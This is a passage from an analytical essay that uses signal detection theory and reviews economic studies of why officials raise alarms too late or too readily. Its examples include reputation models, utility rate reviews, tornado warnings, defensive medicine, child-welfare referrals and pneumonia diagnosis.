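With a social cost ratio of 200 and an R of 21, this comes to 10, the same ratio as for the self-protective official in the first worked example. The official's threshold now depends on the size of the disaster again. If the social cost ratio rises to 2,000, the official's ratio rises to 92 and the threshold falls from 9% to about 1%. But society's threshold falls in about the same proportion, so the official still demands odds of danger about 20 times too high. Concern for the public thus removes the model's strangest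 conclusion, that the official ignores the damage altogether, but the official still warns too late.

Concern for society's losses also limits the harm from capped sanctions. An official who gives those losses some weight has a lower threshold for a $10 billion flood than for a $1 billion one. The gap between the official's threshold and society's grows with the size of the disaster at first, then levels off. The two thresholds still cross at $1 billion, because the official's personal losses and society's are in the same proportion there.

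### When silence is the safe choice

Officials can be reluctant to raise the alarm even if nobody will punish them for a mistake, because they want others to think well of their judgement. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, modelled an adviser who recommends either a risky project or the safe alternative. Nobody, including the adviser, knows whether the adviser's ability is high or low. If the project goes ahead, its success raises the adviser's reputation and its failure lowers it. Safe advice leaves the reputation unchanged because it produces no outcome by which to judge the adviser.

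Recommending the project is a fair gamble for the average adviser who does so, because outsiders who respond correctly to evidence should neither raise nor lower their opinion of that adviser on average. But outsiders see only the recommendation, not how confident the adviser was, so they judge everyone who recommends the project by the same standard. An adviser who is only just confident enough to recommend it is more likely to fail than the others and can expect to lose reputation. Such an adviser prefers the safe option, even when the project is worth trying.

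In Lukyanov and colleagues' numerical example, advisers who recommend the project are 64% confident on average and can expect to keep their reputation. An adviser at the cutoff is 52.5% confident and can expect the probability that outsiders assign to their having high ability to fall from 50% to 48%. The efficient cutoff is 50% confidence, so the distortion is small, at 0.1 in log-odds compared with 3.0 in the first worked example. The example is only illustrative, as they stress, but it suggests that concern for reputation need not produce a large gap when the adviser also shares the organisation's goals.

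The model is about projects, and how it applies to alarms depends on which choice keeps people from learning the outcome. Silence corresponds to the model's safe option if people check after an alarm but not after silence, as is mostly the case with cracks in aircraft wings. A technician with a borderline image then has the same reason to stay silent as the adviser has to recommend the safe option. With a hurricane, by contrast, people learn the outcome whether or not officials raise the alarm.

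Sometimes raising the alarm is the safe choice for an official's reputation. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer must decide whether to certify a technology that nobody has run at scale. If the engineer refuses, the technology never runs and nobody learns whether it would have failed, so the same concern for reputation leads to too much caution. Because this concern can move the threshold either way, predicting a late alarm also requires knowing what people would find out in each case.

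The result also depends on advisers not knowing their own ability. Lukyanov and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Chen in which advisers do know it and can recommend too many risky projects. A confident official might similarly raise an alarm on thin evidence to show good judgement.

Advisers who dislike risk have another reason to stay silent. In *Endogenous Vindication*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) studied an expert who can release or withhold a certificate that a client needs before starting a project. Outsiders can infer from the certificate exactly what the expert knew, so releasing it may raise or lower the expert's reputation but doesn't change it on average. An expert whose career payoff rises in proportion to reputation always releases a certificate that the client would use. The expert withholds one only if a fall in reputation hurts more than an equal rise helps, as it does for someone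 who dislikes uncertainty about future income.

In this model, a more thorough response can also discourage the expert from speaking. When the client works harder on the project, a failure is harder to blame on poor execution, so it damages the expert more. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that making it easier for the client to work hard can lead the expert to withhold the certificate permanently, though they do not claim that it usually does. Alarms could have the same problem. If investigators follow up every alarm carefully, false ones become unmistakable, and officials who fear for their reputations may raise fewer alarms.

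### Who complains about a mistake?

People with an interest in the decision can also determine which errors become public. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, studied American public utility commissions, the state bodies that regulate what electricity companies charge. The alarm in this case is a rate review, which a commission can open to bring a company's prices down when its costs fall. If the review is unjustified, and so a false alarm, the company will complain loudly. If the commission does nothing, the company has no reason to complain, and households may never learn that they are paying too much.

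In Leaver's model, commissioners want to make good decisions and to have peers and future employers think them able. Each commissioner receives a signal about the company's costs, and abler commissioners receive more accurate signals. Unlike Lukyanov and colleagues' advisers, they know how able they are. The company announces that it will reveal the truth about its costs only if the commissioner is tough. Able commissioners welcome this because they expect to be right more often than people assume. Less able commissioners expect to be right less often, so they sometimes do nothing even when their signal suggests that costs are falling.

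If these commissioners always did nothing, any tough decision would be proof of ability, and they would want to make one too. In equilibrium they therefore follow the signal in some cases and ignore it in others, and reviews are too rare overall. The direction of the bias depends on which mistakes the company chooses to expose. If it exposed undeserved leniency instead, commissioners would be too tough, and if every mistake came to light, they would follow their signals.

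Leaver tested the model using the length of commissioners' terms. A commissioner with a longer term has more years to enjoy having made a good decision, and will be judged by future employers later. Longer terms should therefore lead to more reviews, especially when costs are falling. Under the rival theory, regulatory capture, companies win regulators over with bribes or favours. Longer terms would make this easier and so lead to fewer reviews.

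Her data cover 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Term length changed in five states during those years, and the average there fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. The share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% to 5% in these five states, and from 57% to 24% in the 24 states where terms stayed long. The fall was 26 percentage points larger in the five states, with a standard error of 15, so this comparison on its own is weak evidence.

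Regressions on the full data set, with controls for the companies' finances and the states' institutions, show a similar pattern. The yearly chance of a review was about 6 percentage points higher with a six-year term than with a five-year term. The increase was 12 points where costs had fallen most, and there was no increase where costs had grown most. This matches the model's prediction and contradicts the capture theory, but the increase did not differ significantly between falling and rising costs in regressions that compared each company only with itself and ignored its past reviews.

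An extra year of term was also associated with lower household bills. Leaver's estimate of 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour implies a saving of less than $7 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. She puts the saving at about $20, but that assumes use of some 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, around three times what an American household typically uses.

The yearbooks behind the data do not consistently record who asked for each review, and companies also ask for reviews when they want to raise their prices. The lower bills suggest that most of the additional reviews were not of that kind. It is harder to rule out that commissioners with longer terms open more reviews because they have had more time to get better at the job. Leaver replies that reviews dropped soon after states shortened commissioners' terms, before the commissioners had lost any experience. This is a reasonable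 argument, but it relies on only 11 states, six of which made the change before 1982. She notes that following individual commissioners over time would be a better test.

Her results also show only the direction of the effect, because she does not know how many reviews would have been justified and so cannot say how far the commissions' thresholds were from society's optimum. Overcharged households are also very different from flood victims. A missed warning that kills people attracts publicity by itself, and bereaved families can complain at least as loudly as a utility. The model applies best to alarms that cost an organised group money and to dangers whose victims are scattered or do not know that anyone could have warned them.

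### When someone else could raise the alarm

A commission knows that the decision is its own, but when several people have seen the same evidence, each may hope that a colleague will take the personal risk. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and Benoît and Dubra treat it as a special case of a model of safety systems. Anyone in the group can prevent the disaster by acting, at a personal cost of 1. If nobody acts, everyone loses D.

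A lone official with a D of 10 would always act. In a group where everyone behaves alike, each person acts with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and staying silent, so for each person the chance that all the others stay silent must be 1/D. When D is 10, nobody acts 1% of the time in a group of two and 3% of the time in a group of three, and the figure approaches 10% as the group grows. Adding people who could raise the alarm therefore makes silence more likely, even though everyone knows the danger is real.

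Benoît and Dubra report that experiments on this prediction have had mixed results. They also cite Skitka and colleagues (2000), who found that two-person crews in simulated cockpits were essentially no better than one person at noticing faults. If both crew members had stayed as alert as someone working alone, they should have noticed considerably more. A second observer may still help in a real agency, because people notice different things.

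### From a high threshold to a late alarm

The official in these models decides only once, but in a developing crisis evidence keeps arriving, and an official who stays silent is usually waiting for more of it. An official whose threshold is too high may still raise the alarm, but too late to help, so it counts as a missed warning.

Statisticians study such decisions as problems of sequential detection. In each period the official either announces the danger or waits. Waiting costs something if the danger has already arrived, while announcing incurs a penalty if it has not. Waiting one more period also gives the danger time to arrive, which makes a false alarm less likely. An official who looks only one period ahead should announce once:

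odds that the danger has arrived > (false-alarm penalty / cost of one period's delay) × chance that it arrives in the next period

If the penalty for a false alarm triples, the odds of a real threat that the official requires before raising the alarm also triple, just as in a single decision. The alarm is delayed by the time the odds take to climb from the old threshold to the new one.

Shatskikh and Ludkovski (2015), in *Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations*, used simulation to solve a fuller version of the problem. An epidemic begins in one population of 2,000 people, and a health official has to announce when it has reached a second. The official knows how many people are ill in the first population but can only estimate the probability that the disease has reached the second. Each period of delay, which the researchers say would typically be a week in practice, carries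 a penalty of 1. They varied the penalty for announcing too early.

| Penalty for a false alarm | Mean time of announcement, in periods | Probability of a false alarm | Mean delay after the disease arrives, in periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.84 | 21.4% | 3.2 |
| 20 | 8.87 | 8.3% | 4.9 |
| 30 | 9.61 | 5.3% | 5.6 |

Tripling the false-alarm penalty from 10 to 30 cuts false alarms by three quarters and postpones the average announcement by 2.8 periods. Announcement times run from the start of the simulation, so they include time before there was anything to detect. The last column excludes that time by subtracting the expected false-alarm penalties from the total costs that Shatskikh and Ludkovski report, which leaves only the cost of delay. On that measure, the delay grows by 2.4 periods.

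The simulation uses a single planner's penalties, and the researchers count wasted reputation, staff time and money among the costs of a premature announcement. But the same results show what happens when the official's penalty differs from society's. Suppose that a false alarm is as bad as 10 periods of delay for society and as bad as 30 for the official. The gap is then ln(3), or 1.1. Society's expected cost under the official's rule is 5.6 for delay plus 0.5 for false alarms, about 16% more in total than the 5.3 under its own rule.

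That modest figure assumes that every period of delay has the same cost, and Shatskikh and Ludkovski acknowledge that a cost that rises with the number of people infected may be more realistic. With their settings, infections grow by about 28% per period early in an outbreak, so waiting another 2.4 periods would mean roughly 1.8 times as many people infected by the announcement. Where harm grows quickly, or where people need a fixed number of hours to get out, even a small extra delay can make an alarm useless. However, the simulation used artificial data, and it shows what an optimal planner would do under each penalty, not how real officials respond to blame.

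Officials may wait longer still if the alarm would expose their own earlier mistake. Lukyanov and colleagues cite work by Halac and Kremer (2020) on managers who learn privately that a project is failing and lose reputation by admitting it. These managers stop too late, and the delay can be longer for projects that looked better at the start. An official who declared a dam safe last year and now sees signs of a leak is in much the same position, because raising the alarm would mean admitting the mistake, and the admission gets worse with each day of delay.

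## When do personal costs make officials raise the alarm too readily?

Officials are likely to raise the alarm too readily when a miss would ruin them and a false alarm would mostly harm other people. Three conditions favour this. The public pays for the precautions, so a needless alarm does the official little harm. A miss has identifiable victims, and investigators can trace it to one person's decision. A recorded alarm protects that person in court, even if it helped no one.

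In an earlier example, an official took the blame for 80% of false alarms but only 20% of visible misses, because several people had handled the evidence. Suppose instead that one official signs every decision, and that a false alarm does each member of the public too little harm to complain about. If that official takes the blame for 80% of visible misses and 20% of false alarms, the expected loss from a miss rises from 8 to 32 and the expected loss from a false alarm falls from 0.8 to 0.2. With the penalties unchanged, the personal cost ratio rises from 10 to 160.

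If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm for society, this official raises the alarm at a probability of 0.6%, while society would prefer a threshold of 4.8%. The threshold gap is −2.1. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the same official's threshold is almost exactly right. At still higher ratios, the official is too slow to raise the alarm, as with capped penalties.

A warning that comes too late for anyone to act on does society almost no good, but having it on record may still protect the official a great deal, because a court will ask whether a warning went out. Judges in L'Aquila and Valencia examined reassurances and delays, while the mayor of Miami apparently faced no penalty for a needless evacuation.

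### Precautions that other people pay for

A forecaster can issue a tornado warning in minutes, but everyone in the warned area then has to decide whether to stop work or get out of bed and take shelter. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year. That is about 50 minutes a year per person. Hardly anyone would complain to the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, about a loss that small, whereas the electricity companies in Leaver's study had far more at stake.

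In those years the agency warned whole counties, which are much larger than the area a tornado damages. In October 2007 it began to draw the warned area around the storm. The study projected that this would shrink warned areas by 70% to 75% and save more than 160 million person-hours a year, worth $1.9 billion. But many people carry on as normal during a warning. If we count only the time people spend sheltering, the projected saving falls to 66 million hours, worth $750 million. Reducing the cost of sheltering under the county warnings by the same proportion gives about $1.1 billion a year instead of $2.7 billion.

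Other estimates of the cost of sheltering are higher. Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, cites one of $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a year. *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* puts the total cost of tornadoes, including deaths, injuries, damage and sheltering, at $4.6 billion a year. By any of these estimates, sheltering is a substantial part of what tornadoes cost the country.

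This doesn't prove that forecasters were protecting themselves, since counties may simply have been the easiest areas to announce. But the figures show how much an official could leave out of the calculation without personal consequences. A forecaster who valued lives as much as society does, but counted only a tenth of the losses false alarms impose on other people, would have a threshold gap of ln(0.1), or −2.3.

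Ugarov compared the time people lose sheltering from tornadoes with the deaths and injuries that warnings prevent, using historical casualty data and a survey of about 1,000 people in tornado-prone states. He estimates that the current warnings are worth $96 million to $140 million a year after subtracting the cost of sheltering, even though about 70% of them are false alarms. The threshold for issuing warnings could still be too low even if they are worthwhile overall, because the most reliable ones might save enough lives to make up for many others that were not worth issuing.

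### Lost trust

People who have repeatedly sheltered for nothing may ignore the next warning, so a false alarm today can lead to deaths in a real tornado years later. The official who raised the false alarm may have changed jobs by then and probably won't share the blame.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculate how this changes the best threshold, starting with the villagers in Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering the boy's call costs $60. If a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring a real wolf costs $600. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the probability of a wolf exceeds 10%. Up to 90% of his calls could then be false, but in the fable the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

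Let C be the cost of taking precautions and L the loss if danger strikes someone who has taken none. If a share q of people comply, a warning at probability p has an expected cost of:

qC + (1 − q)pL

Staying silent has an expected cost of pL, so a warning is worthwhile when p exceeds C/L, whatever the value of q. People who ignore the warning do not affect this choice, because they neither pay for precautions nor benefit from them. The best threshold changes only if compliance depends on how often people have heard false alarms.

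Roulston and Smith assume that people comply less with warnings as the false-alarm ratio rises. This ratio is the share of alarms that turn out to be false, which is different from the false-alarm rate. A higher threshold lowers the ratio, so the forecaster gives up some useful warnings but more people act on the rest.

In the simplest version, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and the share of people who comply equals the threshold. If the forecaster warns at 30%, for example, 30% of people act. When precautions cost very little compared with the possible loss, the average loss at threshold t is:

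(L/2) × (1 − t + t³)

This is lowest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%. Suppose precautions cost 1% of L. Without warnings, people lose half of L on average. If everyone complied, a warning threshold of 1% would cut the average loss to 1% of L. But in this version only 1% of people comply at that threshold, so the average loss is 49.5% of L. A threshold of 58% reduces it to 31% of L. The UK Met Office used a similar threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it.

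The assumption that compliance equals the threshold is arbitrary. A more flexible version sets compliance equal to the threshold raised to a power λ. Everyone complies if λ is zero, and higher values mean less tolerance of false alarms. Raising the threshold to account for lost trust helps most when people are moderately tolerant and confident forecasts are fairly common. With a λ of about 0.2 and precautions that again cost 1% of the loss, the best threshold is about 30%. Using it instead of 1% raises compliance from 40% to 79% and cuts average costs by more than half. An official who ignored the loss of trust and warned at 1% would have a threshold gap of −3.7, which is larger than the gap of 3.0 in the first worked example and in the opposite direction.

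For many real dangers, adjusting the threshold would make little difference. If confident forecasts are rare and people respond only when danger is nearly certain, few people act on warnings at any threshold, and the best threshold lowers average costs by less than 5%. Roulston and Smith also say that the relationship between the threshold and compliance is poorly understood. The model therefore shows only that lost trust could justify a much higher threshold.

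In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter looked for the effect in casualties by comparing parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. If tornadoes would otherwise kill 50 people a year, this would mean 6 to 15 more deaths. They estimate that a fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

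They also found that false alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. If that is right, a slightly higher threshold would have left casualties about the same and saved some sheltering time, so the threshold was probably a little too low. But the regression included no data on whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons it did not fully control for, such as tornadoes that are harder to see coming.

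In *False alarms and close calls*, Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) question the conventional view that false alarms make people less willing to respond. They also object to the way the Weather Service counts false alarms. In 2003 the national false alarm ratio was 0.76, which means only about one warning in four preceded a confirmed tornado. The ratio counts close calls as false alarms. Someone who sees a tornado pass just outside the warned area is unlikely to think the warning was a mistake, so the official ratio may overstate how many false alarms people feel they have had.

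More recent evidence suggests that most people still respond to warnings. In Ugarov's survey, 55% said they would shelter at home or nearby after an ordinary warning, and about a third said they would look for more information first. He estimates that an ordinary warning implies a 35% chance of a tornado within ten miles. In his mail survey, 60% said they would do something at a 20% chance, and in his internet survey 59% said they would at a 10% chance. These are stated intentions, and "doing something" includes checking the forecast. But he also cites a survey of people in the path of a tornado in Oklahoma City, in which almost 90% eventually took shelter or left, though some of those who did neither may not have survived to answer.

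If people treat a warning as a reason to check what is happening, each false alarm wastes less of their time and perhaps damages their trust less. The wording of warnings may matter too. Ugarov cites a 2015 study by LeClerc and Joslyn in which giving people probabilities improved their decisions and weakened the "cry wolf" effect. That effect seems to be real, but Americans still pay attention to tornado warnings after many years in which most were false. Even a modest fall in response could lead to more deaths if it is greatest among people in mobile homes, who may have to leave to be safe.

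### Warning of the worst case

Officials may exaggerate a danger as well as warn of it too readily. The psychologist Peter McGraw made this argument in August 2011, days after Hurricane Irene, in a public radio report carried by WYSO. He said officials could match their warnings to the odds or "present the worst possible case that people might face". People might then complain of hype, but he thought their complaints would be nothing like the outrage of someone whose house is destroyed after an official said it was safe to stay. This was an expert's view of officials' incentives, and he offered no evidence that anyone had exaggerated the danger from Irene.

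McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, asked 111 Princeton students how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent various terrorist attacks. On a scale from 0 to 6, blame averaged 3.5 for an attack with a hijacked airliner and 2.9 for one with a truck bomb, although the students thought a truck bomb was more likely. Across students, blame for an attack was almost unrelated to how likely they thought it was, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.09.

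Most students in a pilot study said the government should consider both the likelihood and the consequences of attacks when it sets its budget. In a later experiment, pointing out an attack's likelihood influenced people's budget priorities before the attack, but not how much they blamed the government afterwards.

These results suggest that a low probability does little to protect officials from blame for a miss. An official who used society's threshold would avoid that blame if people faulted officials only for staying silent when the probability was above it. But if people blame officials for every serious miss, officials have a reason to warn of unlikely dangers too, and to describe them in the strongest terms.

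The experiments tested only part of McGraw's argument, because they measured blame for attacks that the government had failed to prevent but not blame for needless warnings. The participants judged imaginary terrorist attacks, and they may think differently about storms, which no government can prevent. Officials also do not always warn of the worst case, as the softened alert in Valencia shows.

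### Can most alarms be false and still be justified?

A long run of false alarms does not prove that the threshold is too low. In the first worked example, 97% of alarms were false even at the threshold that was best for society. The boy in the fable could have been right to call even if nine out of ten of his calls were false.

This objection is correct, and it applies to much of the evidence that people use to accuse officials of raising the alarm too readily. A better test is to look at the least convincing alarms, the ones that a slightly higher threshold would have prevented. At society's threshold of 0.5% in the worked example, only about one in 200 of these borderline alarms is genuine, and the harm it prevents just offsets the harm done by the other 199. If fewer than one in 200 were genuine, the official's threshold would be too low, even if the official's alarms were right much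 more often on average.

Few agencies record how strong the evidence was for each alarm, so this test is hard to run directly. Researchers can instead look for a change in the law that affected officials' personal costs but not the danger. If officials then raised fewer alarms and harm did not increase, the alarms they stopped raising were probably not worth raising. Economists have looked for such changes in medicine.

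### Defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is care that doctors provide, or avoid, mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Ordering a scan for a patient who is probably healthy is a kind of alarm, and in the United States it meets all three conditions. An insurer or the government usually pays for most of the scan. A missed diagnosis involves a named patient and a medical record, and a scan on that record is evidence that the doctor was careful. To win a malpractice case, a patient must show that a breach of professional standards caused an injury, which is seldom possible after an unnecessary scan.

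Doctors rarely pay damages themselves, because most carry malpractice insurance. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, cite survey data in which 31% of American doctors had been sued during their careers, and more than 70% of the cases ended without a payment. The personal cost to doctors is mostly stress, lost time and harm to their reputation.

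Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied all elderly patients treated for serious heart disease under Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme, in 1984, 1987 and 1990. State laws that directly reduced doctors' liability, for example by capping damages, cut medical spending by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. According to *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the extra treatment that liability prompted had cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. If so, doctors' thresholds for intensive treatment had been too low by most standards.

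Later studies reached different conclusions. The Congressional Budget Office found in 2006 that damage caps reduced Medicare's hospital spending by 5.2%, but when the office allowed for earlier differences in hospital prices, the estimate fell to 1.6% and was not statistically significant. Paik, Black and Hyman (2017), in *Damage caps and defensive medicine, revisited*, examined nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. They found no significant change in hospital spending and a rise of about 4% in spending under Medicare Part B, which pays for physicians' services. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* acknowledges that their data could not show what physicians were doing differently, or why.

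Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black (2017), in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine*, looked for an explanation in the records of about 2 million Medicare patients a year. They compared the same nine states with 20 that had no caps. Heart stress tests became more common after the caps, and so did CT and MRI scans in most versions of the analysis. Most estimates of these increases were between 4% and 6%. Invasive heart procedures did not become more common and may have declined by a similar percentage. They found no sign that mortality changed.

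Doctors ordered more tests after their liability fell, which seems to contradict the idea of defensive medicine. Moghtaderi and colleagues point to their companion study of patients with possible heart disease. Doctors investigated the same share of patients as before, but more often began with a stress test instead of threading a catheter into the heart. They were also much less likely to use a catheter after a stress test. Doctors seem to have demanded stronger evidence before the more invasive procedure, with the additional stress tests replacing some of those procedures. Another possibility is that doctors became more willing to take on risky patients, which would also increase the number of tests.

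Damage caps are a weak test because they limit payments that mostly come from insurers. Military hospitals offer a stronger test. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but their families can, and anyone can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, using the other patients to adjust for general differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients moved to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

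Both methods showed that spending on hospital inpatients was about 5% lower when they could not sue, with no measurable harm to them. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that diagnostic testing was 22% lower. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence on spending suggestive. They also warn that military doctors are more likely to be salaried and that active-duty patients are healthier than most people. A missed test is less dangerous for healthy patients, so the finding of no measurable harm may not apply to older or sicker ones.

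Liability does not always lead to more intervention. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Frakes and Gruber found more caesarean sections among births covered by the same military immunity. A caesarean can itself injure the mother and lead to a lawsuit, so performing one does not clearly lower the doctor's legal risk. Among the results on obstetric procedures that Courtemanche and Garuccio review, ten show less intervention after doctors' liability fell, ten show more and thirty show no clear change. Liability may have equally mixed effects on an official's incentives when the alarm can directly hurt someone, as a hospital evacuation can.

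Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce the use of services other than diagnostic tests and obstetrics, without generally making patients worse off. The evidence on tests is mixed. The reviewers note that a result of "no effect" may only mean that a study was too imprecise to find one. The same caution applies to the reassuring results on patients' health. A few studies in the review found more deaths from complications or more safety incidents after caps. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and a hospital association, whose members would gain from lower liability, partly funded it.

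Simple correlations add little evidence on this question. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments admitted more low-risk patients where malpractice claims were more common. But both rates fell between 2008 and 2017, so a shared trend could explain some of the association.

The military study gives the clearest evidence that liability makes doctors too ready to test, but the shift in their threshold may be small. Suppose doctors order a test for 30% of the patients who can sue, few of these patients have the disease, and d′ is 1.5. If the 22% reduction comes entirely from testing fewer patients, the share tested falls to 23%. The cutoff then rises by 0.2 standard deviations, which is 0.3 in log-odds, or a tenth of the gap in the first worked example. But an insured doctor who loses a lawsuit usually keeps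 their job and licence. An official who expects dismissal or prosecution after a miss has more to fear, and could lower the threshold further.

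## How has the gap been measured, and what was found?

Measuring the threshold gap requires comparing two cost ratios that agencies don't record. Researchers have instead used agencies' records of alarms and outcomes. Some infer the cost ratio that would explain a set of decisions. Others calculate society's best threshold and compare it with the rule an agency follows, or track one agency's threshold over many years. Most of this research is not about blame, so even a large gap may be unrelated to what officials personally stand to lose.

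### Inferring the ratio from decisions

If people choose the thresholds that suit their costs, an analyst can work out those costs from their decisions. The calculation starts from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Let z(H) and z(F) be the points on a standard normal distribution that have those shares of it below them, so that a rate of 50% gives 0 and a rate of 2.5% gives −1.96. In the textbook case of two normal distributions with equal spread, d′ equals z(H) − z(F), and the likelihood ratio of the evidence at the cutoff is:

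exp[(z(F)² − z(H)²) / 2]

At the cutoff, an alarm and silence have the same expected loss for the decision-maker. The rule for the best threshold therefore also works backwards:

implied cost ratio = ((1 − base rate) / base rate) / likelihood ratio at the cutoff

The self-protective official in the first worked example had a hit rate of 38% and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, and 2% of the situations were dangerous. These rates give a z(H) of −0.31 and a z(F) of −1.81, and therefore a likelihood ratio of 4.9. The odds against danger are 49 to 1, so the implied cost ratio is 49/4.9, or 10, which matches the ratio assumed in the example.

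But the analyst has to supply the base rate, so the result is wrong if the official assumed a different one. The implied ratio also combines the official's own losses with the weight the official gives to society's losses. It can show how far the actual threshold is from society's optimum, but not how much of that distance comes from the official's own losses.

In a conference poster, *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, Herzog (2016) applied this kind of calculation to 28 emergency physicians from an earlier study of how doctors triage injured patients. The result, which Herzog calls a benefits–harms ratio, ranged from 16 to 45 for the middle 90% of the physicians. The abstract is unclear about the order of the ratio. If its name gives the order, a miss was 16 times as bad as a false alarm for physicians at one end of the range and 45 times as bad for those at the other. Their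 thresholds would then be 5.9% and 2.2%, so physicians at the two ends would make different decisions about a patient with a 4% chance of serious injury.

This spread implies that some of the physicians had the wrong threshold, even though nobody has established society's ratio. The two ends of the range are 1.0 apart in log-odds, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more from society's optimum. Some of the spread may be chance, and the calculation does not show which physicians were wrong or why. Herzog proposes using such ratios as feedback, since doctors are often unaware of the trade-off their decisions imply.

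### Child welfare referrals

Mumpower and McClelland (2014), in *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality*, applied the same method to a whole system, the American child protection agencies, which received about 3.4 million reports of suspected abuse or neglect in 2011. They treated a report, or referral, as the alarm, and counted it as a hit if the agency substantiated it. They used a national survey of professionals such as teachers and police officers to estimate how many maltreated children nobody had referred.

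In California in 2010, referrals reached 46% of maltreated Black children and 10% of other Black children. The likelihood ratio at the cutoff was 2.28 and the odds against maltreatment were 19.2 to 1, so the implied cost ratio was 19.2/2.28, or 8.4. The system behaved as if missing one maltreated child were as bad as making 8.4 unfounded referrals. Mumpower and McClelland give these ratios for three groups, under two definitions of maltreatment:

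| | Children harmed or endangered | Children already harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.42 | 59.91 |
| Hispanic | 7.29 | 16.73 |
| White | 6.35 | 13.72 |

Under the broader definition, the groups may differ less than the table suggests. Recalculating from Mumpower and McClelland's published rates gives ratios of about 7.6 for Hispanic children and 7.8 for white children. Under the narrower definition, the recalculation confirms that the ratio for Black children was much higher than for the other groups.

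For Black children, the choice of definition changes the implied ratio by a factor of seven, although the referrals are the same. The narrower definition counts far fewer children as missed, so the hit rate rises from 46% to 94% and the system appears to give much more weight to avoiding misses. Any inferred cost ratio depends on what counts as a real danger, and another reasonable definition could produce a very different ratio.

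Mumpower and McClelland also distinguish the average referral from the borderline one. Under the broader definition, the system made about four unfounded referrals for each maltreated Black child it found, but lowering the threshold to find one more would have added about eight unfounded referrals.

They do not say which group's threshold is right, because that depends on how society values the two errors. They also warn that the differences do not prove prejudice, since poverty or measurement error could contribute. Substantiation is a poor stand-in for the truth, because other researchers have found that children in unsubstantiated cases often need much the same services as those in substantiated ones. The referrals came from teachers, police officers, relatives, neighbours and many others, so no single official's personal costs could explain the ratio.

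### When skill differs too

This method separates the threshold from the quality of the evidence when researchers have reliable hit and false-alarm rates for each person. Often they know only how many alarms each person raises, and many have assumed that everyone is equally skilled. If so, a doctor who diagnoses more patients must have a lower threshold and should miss fewer cases.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, tested this on 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. The alarm is a diagnosis of pneumonia, which normally leads to antibiotics. Each X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so assignment was close to random once the researchers adjusted for place and time. Their main analysis covers 4.7 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists.

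Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the share diagnosed from 8.9% to 12.3%. The share of patients who went home with undiagnosed pneumonia was 0.2% for a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates and 1.8% for one at the 90th. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more would not miss more, so they must also differ in skill.

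Two hypothetical radiologists show how this can happen. Both regard a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and 5.1% of their patients have pneumonia. They differ only in d′.

| | More skilled (d′ = 3) | Less skilled (d′ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| Patients with missed pneumonia | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Cost ratio inferred by assuming a d′ of 2.5 for both | 5.1 | 8.4 |

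The less skilled radiologist finds it harder to rule out pneumonia and compensates by diagnosing more patients. An analyst who looked only at diagnosis rates would conclude that this radiologist was much more afraid of missing a case, even though both radiologists weigh the errors identically. Telling the less skilled radiologist to diagnose fewer patients would make matters worse. Chan and colleagues similarly find that forcing radiologists to diagnose at the same rate could do harm, while improving their skill could do much more good.

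### When only some errors come to light

Estimating each radiologist's cost ratio was harder, because doctors often cannot tell whether a patient had pneumonia once the patient has taken antibiotics. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when an undiagnosed patient returned within ten days and was diagnosed with pneumonia. They therefore knew the share of patients each radiologist diagnosed with pneumonia (P) and the share whose pneumonia the radiologist missed (M), but not how many of the diagnoses were right.

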